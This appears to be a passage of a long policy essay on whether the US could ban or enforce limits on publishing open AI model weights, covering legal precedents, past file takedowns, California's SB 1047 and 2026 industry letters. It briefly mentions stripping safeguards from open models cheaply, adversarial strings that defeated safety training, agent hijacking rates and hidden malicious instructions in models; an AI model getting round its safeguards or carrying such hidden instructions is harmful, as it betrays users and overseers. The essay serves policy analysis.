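Hawley borrowed his bill's penalties from export-control law, but that law is a poor model for a ban on publication. The Commerce Department's rules generally exempt software and technical information that anyone can obtain without restriction. A developer might therefore need a licence to send a model to one Chinese company but not to publish it for everyone. Gupta and Reddie also cite a directive that protects basic research meant for open publication, and argue that Hawley's bill would override decades of such protection.

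The US government once investigated a programmer for putting software online. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, in 1991, when US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported it illegally and closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who discloses secret nuclear weapons data can go to prison for life if she intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country. If she only has reason to believe that someone will use the data that way, the maximum is ten years. A law on weights would need something closer to the lesser offence, because most publishers of models do not want to hurt anyone. But nuclear weapons data has few civilian uses, whereas nearly all users of open-weight models use them harmlessly. A publisher could have reason to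 expect some misuse of almost any capable model.

Select-agent law covers a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who knowingly possesses one without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years, even if they planned no attack. The list defines the offence much more clearly than a ban on "dangerous" organisms would. An AI agency could likewise list the models it had found too dangerous to publish, but it would have to test each one before release. Copying the ban on possession would also criminalise people who had already downloaded a listed model.

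The law treats a pathogen differently from information about it. Scientists have published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, for instance, but a laboratory needs federal approval to possess the reconstructed virus. Model weights are also information, but someone with suitable computers can use them immediately, whereas turning a genome into a virus takes laboratory work.

Federal law also sets a prison term of up to 20 years for distributing instructions for making bombs or weapons of mass destruction, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended someone to use them for a violent federal crime, or knew that a particular recipient planned to. A company that publishes a model for ordinary business or research reasons has no such intent. A new law to stop that company would have to drop this requirement, as select-agent law does, even though courts may regard model weights as speech.

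## Whether a ban on a digital file can be enforced

A penalty deters only people the authorities can find, and it does nothing about copies already in circulation. When governments and companies have tried to stop a file from spreading, they have usually started after it was online.

### Four files that people tried to stop

Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, went online in June 1991. He gave it to friends to upload and asked one of them to mark a posting on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, as "US only". Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory and did little to keep the program in the country. By September 1992, volunteers around the world had helped him produce a version in about ten languages, and US Customs took an interest shortly afterwards.

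Exporting encryption software was still illegal after prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, as Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), warned in *News Release*. He guessed that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a file on an American site is not an export. Four years later the government gave up most of the restriction. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone post free encryption source code without a review, as long as they told the agency where it was. PGP had been available throughout, and Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, thinks the investigation made it more popular.

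Film studios won a court order against DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted it in autumn 1999, and hundreds of websites soon carried it. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, but some sites refused. In January 2000 the studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, and the court forbade him to post the program or knowingly link to it. *US Second Circuit Court of Appeals Decision* (2001) upheld the order. The trial judge had acknowledged that DeCSS was still widely available, but he hoped the ruling would put others on notice.

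A second case, in California, relied on trade-secret law. In January 2000 the DVD industry won an order that stopped Andrew Bunner from posting DeCSS. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2001), which took Bunner's side, wrote that the industry had conceded it could not enforce a trade secret against innocent people who came across it. According to *California Appellate Court Rules DeCSS Ban Unlawful*, an appeals court lifted the order on 27 February 2004 because the industry had not shown that the information was still secret when Bunner posted it. The foundation says thousands of websites had carried the program by then.

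In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printed plastic pistol. People downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the group to take its files down while officials decided whether posting them was an illegal arms export. The group complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites.

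Defense Distributed sued, and in 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let it publish. The group reposted its files in late July, but within days a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. The group's founder, Cody Wilson, began selling the files by mail instead. In 2021 another appeals court let the government transfer control of most such files to the Commerce Department. Commerce generally doesn't restrict published files, but it made an exception for guns. Posting ready-to-print files for a working firearm therefore still requires a licence, though copies of the Liberator plans are still easy to find.

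Meta announced its LLaMA language model in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers only. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices under copyright law, including one over a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that held only a script for downloading the weights. It is doubtful whether copyright protects numbers that a machine produced, and Meta does not appear to have tested the question by suing anyone. By 10 March a programmer had released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. The leaked weights stayed in circulation, and in July Meta released the weights of a successor for free.

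### What carries over to model weights

In these cases the law could control identifiable publishers, such as Corley or Defense Distributed, but not the strangers who already had the file. A ban that officials applied only after someone had published a model would probably have the same limit. Officials would still have a stronger legal basis than Meta had, because they would not need to rely on copyright.

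The main difference from PGP is that few organizations can make a frontier model. Zimmermann finished PGP at home in the first half of 1991, whereas a frontier model takes a company with thousands of chips, so a government can usually tell who might publish the next one. Stopping a release might also achieve more. A retired National Security Agency official told Zimmermann that the agency had particularly worried about PGP's source code, because many people could learn from it how to write strong encryption themselves. Outsiders can learn much less from weights about how to train a comparable model.

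Copying weights, though, is cheap. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Amazon's Ergo. At one byte per parameter the file is 1.05 terabytes, and the time to send it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second is:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours 20 minutes

If everyone who has the file keeps sending copies at that speed, one at a time, the number of copies doubles every 2 hours 20 minutes, and one copy becomes more than 1,000 within a day. Many home connections upload far more slowly. At 50 megabits a second, sending the file takes nearly two days, but BitTorrent shortens this by letting many people each send a part.

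Running the model is much harder than copying it. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 525 gigabytes, so holding them in memory requires seven accelerators (specialised AI chips) with 80 gigabytes each. Processing requests takes further memory. The table shows the same calculation for other model sizes.

| Parameters | File at one byte each | Download at 1 gigabit a second | 80 GB accelerators needed to hold the weights at half a byte each |
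|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 GB | 1 minute | 1 (a good laptop will also do) |
| 70 billion | 70 GB | 9 minutes | 1 |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | 405 GB | 54 minutes | 3 |
| 1.05 trillion | 1.05 TB | 2 hours 20 minutes | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 2.8 TB | 6 hours 13 minutes | 18 |

Few individuals own seven such chips, but anyone with a credit card can try to rent them. A machine with eight costs $16 an hour, at $2 per chip. The need for hardware therefore helps enforce a ban on the largest models only if chip rental companies take part. It doesn't help enforce a ban on small models, which people can run at home.

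### Where officials could apply a ban

A ban works best against the developer before release, because officials are dealing with one company whose staff, computers and money they can find. Such a company can also react quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, according to Lawfare.

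A developer that obeys a ban can still lose its weights to a thief or a careless partner, so the law would also need to require developers to secure their weights against leaks like LLaMA's. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 had a different gap. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, exempted any model whose weights were "published", as export rules generally do. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

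The government could order American sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to remove a model. This would deter casual users, who mostly get their models from a few well-known places, and it might slow the spread for the first few days. But a site can only remove a file it recognises. It can compare hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents), but changing a single weight produces a different hash, and people often change models by compressing or fine-tuning them. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The order would also not cover Chinese hosting sites or BitTorrent.

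American courts treat computer code as speech, but the appeals court in the DeCSS case upheld the ban because it targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Courts split over similar challenges to encryption export controls, depending on whether they saw the software as mainly expressive or functional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

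Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller Together AI can offer open-weight models on their own machines, but they would almost certainly drop a model that the law forbade. A customer who rents only the chips and loads her own copy is harder to stop. The provider would have to inspect her files or monitor her programs, and honest businesses would object to that. Verifying her identity would be easier, and although it would not prevent an attack, it could help investigators afterwards.

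Heavy pressure on reputable providers can also backfire. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that if those providers stopped serving Chinese models, startups would turn to "sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Attackers would do the same, and a provider that ignores the ban is unlikely to keep good records of its customers.

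**Companies that use the model in their products** are easy to regulate because they are easy to find. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service agent, and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A ban could end most such use within months, since few companies would risk prosecution to save money on customer service. But it would do little about misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to a ban on Chinese models for this reason, saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, so he was arguing against his company's commercial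 interest.

To find a forbidden model on a private user's computer, the police would need to search the computer or monitor a great deal of internet traffic. They might find one while investigating another crime and add a charge, but they could not search enough homes to make the file scarce.

### Models published abroad

A ban would be harder to enforce against a laboratory in Beijing than against an American company. Congress could extend the ban to foreigners who publish models for American users, and prosecutors could charge the laboratory's executives. But China has no extradition treaty with the United States and would have little reason to hand them over. The charges might keep the executives from travelling to some countries, and the company might lose American business, but the weights would stay online.

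Even friendly countries may disagree about what counts as a crime. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen over DeCSS after complaints from the film industry. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeals court did the same that December. By then an American court had forbidden Corley to post the program Johansen had helped write.

The United States could instead bar its own people from using a foreign model, but this would not necessarily prevent misuse. Suppose an American hospital, an American criminal and a criminal abroad all want the same Chinese model. The hospital would obey the ban. The American criminal already expects to break more serious laws, and the criminal abroad is outside American jurisdiction but can still attack the hospital's computers. The ban might leave the hospital worse defended if its security staff had relied on the model. In *Restrict the Availability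 of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA acknowledged that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to develop such models do not restrict them too.

A ban on domestic use makes more sense as a way to protect the users themselves. The Manhattan Institute cites a US government test in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on American ones. It also warns that a developer could hide malicious instructions in a model, though nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state has done so. An American company that stops using such a model avoids these risks even if everyone else keeps using it. That is a reason to keep some models out of power stations, but doing so would do little to stop a terrorist from downloading them.

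The American government has considered limits on Chinese open-weight models, mostly aimed at their use. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers to protect supply chains, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. The idea returned in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, drawing on Axios, lists several options that officials had discussed:

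- putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist
- issuing a government warning about security risks
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures.

The Hindustan Times reports that the first option would probably force American companies to get a licence before using a listed laboratory's technology. This seems overstated, because the Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company. The government would need another rule to forbid American companies from downloading a listed laboratory's models. The third option would be more effective against commercial use, because no host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws.

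Officials did not agree on a general ban. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds. Developers could evade such a ban by renaming or slightly altering a model, unless the ban also covered derivatives. By November the administration was considering a much milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they used Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support, and noted that the government had so far not restricted Chinese AI companies. A US government website had been using a model from Alibaba.

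China's government could order Chinese laboratories to keep their weights private, which an American court cannot do. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control. Some readers took President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "encourage open source and openness" as a promise not to issue such an order, but Webster points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable. If Webster is right, American diplomats may have more influence over Chinese releases than American prosecutors do.

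The United States can also try to limit what Chinese laboratories can train. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports and action against companies that build their models by distilling American ones. These measures would intervene at an earlier stage than a ban on publication and would not require anyone to track down copies of files. But they would slow harmless models along with dangerous ones, and critics argue that cutting off American chips mainly helps China's own chip industry grow.

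### Whether deterring a few companies is enough

Advocates of a ban have a good reply to the history of PGP and DeCSS, which is that only a few companies can train a frontier model. If those companies never publish the weights, the authorities don't need to catch every downloader. Large companies also have far more to lose than Zimmermann or Corley did, and Anthropic's response to the Commerce Department suggests that they would obey a clear order even when it was expensive. The four cases are weak evidence against this kind of ban, because in each of them the authorities or the company acted when the file was already circulating.

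The reply works only if the law covers the companies that would otherwise publish first. Suppose an American company finishes a closed model with a dangerous new hacking ability in January. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag holds, a foreign laboratory will publish an equivalent between May and August. An American ban would delay publication only if an American company would have published one sooner. Preventing a March release, for example, would gain two to five months.

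At the end of 2026, the second case looks more likely. Chinese models lead most of the open-weight rankings, and the American companies with the strongest models already keep their weights private. A ban would still guard against one of those companies deciding to publish, which could matter a great deal if its model were far ahead of any Chinese model.

A delay of a few months can help in computer security, where defenders can use the time to repair software. It helps much less against a biological weapon. Amodei thinks those defences would take years to build even in the best case. An American ban on its own is therefore least useful against biological weapons, the danger that most strongly motivates it.

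The advocates' reply would be much stronger if China adopted the same ban. The two governments could then stop all the leading publishers, and the delay would depend on how long training remained too expensive for anyone else. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. Far more organisations could then train and publish one, including some in countries that had not joined the ban. A joint ban might thus delay the publication of a dangerous model by a few years, whereas an American ban alone would delay it by a few months at most, based on AISI's estimate.

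## The reaction of open-source developers and industry

A ban that delayed one dangerous model would also keep harmless ones from researchers, companies and hobbyists. Many of them began to object in 2023, before most safety groups had published their plans. They were responding to a more general idea, then popular among AI policy researchers, that governments should license frontier models.

### The first objections

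In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the free machine-learning course fast.ai, published the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that a developer who had to guarantee the safety of the model itself could comply only by keeping it from the public. The developer's staff and anyone who stole the model would still have all of it, while everyone else got a restricted product. If models become as powerful as the regulators fear, he thought, this would give a few people enormous power. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI and leave its development unrestricted.

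Howard's worry about insiders becomes more serious as models get stronger. But his alternative works only if ordinary people with powerful models can protect one another from the few who attack, which is doubtful for engineered diseases.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met in England for the first international summit on AI safety. More than 70 people signed at first, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They granted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signatories disagreed about how developers should release open models, so the statement is good evidence that they supported openness in general, but not that they supported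 publishing every model.

NTIA received more than 300 comments when it asked the public about open weights in February 2024. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, worked with Mozilla to organise a letter from non-profits and academics. The letter asked the government to act only on clear evidence that open models add risk beyond that of closed ones, and then to choose narrow measures. NTIA's report that July followed much the same reasoning.

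### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024). Soon afterwards the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) claimed that the bill would "stifle open-source AI".

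Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer of a covered model would have had to judge for itself whether the model was safe to release, without needing a permit, and the state attorney general could have sued it for judging carelessly. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million, so a drop of less than 30% in the price of computing would have exempted a model trained with that much.

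Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include tests for what other people might do to the model later, such as removing its safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An open-weight developer would have found this requirement harder to meet, because it could not rely on refusals that downloaders can remove.

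The bill also included a form of marginal risk test. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. A developer could defend a release by pointing to a textbook or a smaller open model, but not a rival's frontier model. That would have kept each frontier release from raising the baseline for judging the next.

Objectors won large changes to the bill before the legislature passed it in August. The table, based on the Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), compares the final version with earlier ones.

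| Subject | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable care", which courts know well |
| Lying in safety documents | perjury, a crime | civil liability |
| Fines | possible for negligent safety practices before any harm | only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Shutdown | unclear whether it applied to published copies | only copies the developer controls |
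| Someone who fine-tunes another company's model | original developer stays responsible, however large the change | becomes responsible after using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and more than $10 million |
| Oversight | a Frontier Model Division with broader powers | a nine-member board with a seat for the open-source community |

The fine-tuning limit gave open-weight developers little relief. It was about four-fifths of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 from scratch, so almost nobody who adapted a downloaded model would have reached it. Read literally, the final text's definition of a derivative also excludes copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which may have been a drafting mistake. The original developer would still have had to test for such changes before release.

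Brookings considers the change to enforcement, which Anthropic requested, the most significant. According to Brookings, the attorney general could sue after the change only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The final text applies that condition to fines but not to court orders, which it lists separately. The attorney general could apparently still have asked a judge to stop a dangerous release in advance, which matters more for open weights than a fine afterwards.

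### False claims about the bill

Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. This was false. At the time, the bill required developers to sign a statement about their model's risks under penalty of perjury, and perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, as Wiener pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) later made the complaint more carefully, arguing that executives would have to swear to judgements about vague and distant risks, and might be afraid to develop models at all. The legislature then removed the perjury clause.

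In the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would soon cover many startups. It counted three existing models, including Llama 3.1, that exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But that limit applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three developers had trained their models from scratch, for which the limit was 10²⁶ FLOP, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached it. Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, although most of the duties fell on developers above the limits.

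Its more general point, that fixed limits on computing power go out of date, was better. In the 1990s, American export controls on "supercomputers" used a limit on computing speed that a modern smartphone would exceed. The drafters had added the $100 million condition to prevent something similar. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, also covered models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP if they were likely to perform as well as one trained with that much. The drafters dropped this provision, which would have helped the law keep up with better training methods but given startups less of the certainty they wanted.

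Supporters made mistakes too. Wiener wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. According to Brookings, the bill then still allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm. Wiener also claimed that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that developers did not have to be able to shut down models that had left their possession. The amendment did limit the duty for derivatives, including unmodified copies, but another line still required a shutdown of "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, and her reading had some basis until the legislature fixed the line in August.

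Wiener was also wrong that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development. Brookings notes that people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find that a company that published a dangerous model had not taken reasonable care. That would have restricted dangerous releases, which was the bill's purpose, but it would have been far from the ban its opponents described.

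### The veto

Li's criticism spread quickly. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li and several members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the others in its letter against it. Lovely considers several of the original claims false, so the list of prominent opponents is weaker evidence against the bill than it looks. Anthropic, which had obtained many of the amendments it wanted, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

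Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He did not mention open models. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

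CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047 and said the bill would have stifled innovation. In their joint release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Opponents of the bill had good reason to celebrate, but Newsom's reasoning could have led to a broader law, because a rule based on a model's actual danger could apply to many smaller open-weight models that SB 1047 did not cover.

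### The open letter of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 started the next dispute. A White House adviser accused the company of copying an American model through distillation, and officials discussed limits on Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter against such limits, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

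Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 companies and organisations.

The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply, create competition and make customers less dependent on one supplier. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition. They write that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws that a closed company would miss. They also defend distillation as an ordinary research method and want the government to address unlawful copying through narrower rules.

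Having more people inspect a model's weights may not make it safer the way having more people read source code makes software safer. A programmer can read source code line by line and correct an error, but, as the Hindustan Times points out, nobody can read weights that way. Researchers can still run experiments on open weights that a hosted service would not allow, which is a real but smaller advantage.

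The letter was mainly a response to possible government limits on Chinese models, and none of the safety groups' bills appears in it. The developer Simon Willison thought the companies had reason to worry after the government's recent restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) also notes in *Open letters about AI development* that four days after the letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published their own. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. A company's support for open weights is therefore weak evidence of whether its researchers want AI development to go faster.

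OpenAI's signature is especially hard to interpret. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies' warnings to officials about powerful open-weight models. The Decoder later reported claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after signing.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July with *Our position on open-weights models* on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weights models without dangerous abilities a public good.

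Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology. He wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model reliably does what it should. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He said testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

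Amodei's statement about a ban is accurate if it means a ban on all open-weight models. But a mandatory test has little effect unless there are consequences for models that fail. Amodei does not say in the post what these would be, though Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator, modelled on the American aviation authority, to screen advanced models before release. If that regulator could refuse permission, Anthropic's plan would work much like the Center for AI Policy's permits, and an open-weight model with a dangerous ability might never pass. Amodei mentions research that may make open weights safer, so he does not regard that result as certain.

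The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They could accept most of Amodei's proposal if a failed test counts as demonstrating harm. But if someone must get hurt first, the protections would come too late for weights that have already been published, because these can't be withdrawn.

Critics accused Anthropic of talking down open weights to protect its business from cheaper competitors. The company has that interest, since it sells access to closed models and was valued at $965 billion in May 2026. But Amodei had opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though a ban would have served that interest. Mandatory testing could still help Anthropic, because it can easily afford the tests and an open-weight rival may find them harder to pass.

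### Four general objections and the answers

Many objectors fear that restrictions would concentrate power in the few companies with closed models. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that AI naturally concentrates economic power because strong models take so much computing power to train and run. He thinks open models help only partly, since their users need it too. He is right about training, but people can rent the chips to run even a very large model, so open weights spread the use of AI widely even if they do not spread the ability to build it.

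ControlAI and MIRI can answer more directly that their plans would also stop the leading companies from building the most powerful systems. Supporters of a law that restricted only publication could not say this, because such a law would leave closed companies free to build whatever they liked.

Restrictions could also harm independent safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". In 2023, for example, researchers led by Andy Zou used open models to find strings of text that defeated safety training, then showed that the same strings worked on ChatGPT and other closed models. The search would have been harder without the weights.

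Supporters of restrictions can reply that researchers could continue to use models that are already public, and that developers could give trusted outsiders access to new ones. The 2023 work supports the first point, since the researchers used fairly weak open models. But results from old models may not hold for new ones, and a company can refuse access to someone it expects to embarrass it. A restriction would do less damage if the law gave qualified researchers a right to study closed models.

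The third complaint is that safety rules **help incumbents**. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls this regulatory capture, meaning that large companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Andreessen Horowitz argued that big companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle paperwork, while startups must pay outside firms. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did. An exemption spares them the cost of complying, but closed companies still gain when an agency blocks a free competing model.

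OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, so they evidently did not expect it to help them much. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge that such regulation serves the largest AI companies. But the bill also placed duties on closed models, and companies that sell closed models would have more reason to support a law that restricted only open weights.

Many developers want the law to **regulate uses of AI instead of the models**. In a letter quoted by Geek News Central (2024), Y Combinator placed responsibility for misuse on "those who abuse these tools". Andreessen Horowitz expected little benefit from a law about models because federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

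Punishing misuse after it happens is a sensible approach to fraud, where the police can often find the offender and a court can compensate the victims. It is much less convincing for a terrorist who expects to die or a hacker abroad whom nobody can arrest. Governments already control dangerous pathogens for this reason. Whether they should treat model weights the same way depends on how much the weights help an attacker.

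### Who gains from open weights

The objectors have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open or closed models, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post* reports that Huang told Axios wider use of capable models raises demand for chips. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that running open models in customers' own data centres would help control costs, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Meta earned its money from advertising when it published Llama, so offering the model for free cost it few sales and put pressure on companies that charged for access.

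Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI developers by August 2024, including open-source ones. It also backed World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li had co-founded, and her critics saw this as a conflict of interest. Most academics have less money at stake, but they would lose models they can study and afford. Civil-liberties groups mainly object to government control over publishing and to secrecy in powerful systems. They aren't fully independent either, since the Center for Democracy and Technology accepts donations from technology companies, and Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

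Volunteers who compress and adapt models at home have perhaps the least financial interest and the fewest lobbyists. Some of their projects have become established organisations, such as EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and signed the 2026 letter. A rule with a high threshold would not restrict most of the training that volunteers do themselves, but they depend on larger developers to publish the models they adapt.

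### Disputes over funding and lobbying

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that the fellows promoted fears of extinction and advocated licensing rules that would help the leading AI companies. They also noted that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

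The report is good evidence that one donor had unusual influence over the advice officials received, but weak evidence that the groups behind the plans to restrict weights were working for AI companies. The State Department paid for Gladstone's report, and Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Policy nothing in the year the center ran out of money. MIRI and ControlAI want to forbid the work that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on for their future.

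A more specific dispute concerned Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The center's action fund sponsored SB 1047 while he held a stake in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services and might have profited from compulsory audits. He announced in July 2024 that he would give up the stake. This removed the financial conflict, but he had already supported the bill for months while holding the stake.

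Opponents of regulation had far more money than its supporters. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. That is over 60 times what the Center for AI Policy needed for a year. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI rules.

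## What lawmakers took up and what they left

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law restricting the publication of model weights, despite the money spent on both sides. Members had proposed licences, compulsory tests and emergency orders, and some of their proposals resemble the safety groups' plans. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the groups influenced them, because many people were proposing the same things at once. Better evidence would be a sponsor who credits a group, a draft that the sponsor and group wrote together, or an unusual clause that appears in both the proposal and a group's plan.

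In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had helped to write. No American bill on frontier models has such a clear link to one of the five groups. The Center for AI Policy came closest. It says three congressional offices accepted its edits to bills, but it did not identify the bills.

### Licensing proposals in the Senate

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were among the first senators to treat published weights as a problem. In June 2023, three months after the LLaMA leak, they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before distributing the model. They argued that a company can update and control a hosted model more effectively than an open one. They warned of fraud, spam, malware and harassment, not epidemics or a loss of human control, and they did not ask for a ban.

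That September the two senators published a short framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. A licensed company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment and report incidents. The framework did not mention weights, and these conditions would not have ruled out publishing them, because a company could test a model first. It also did not propose prison for developing a model without a licence.

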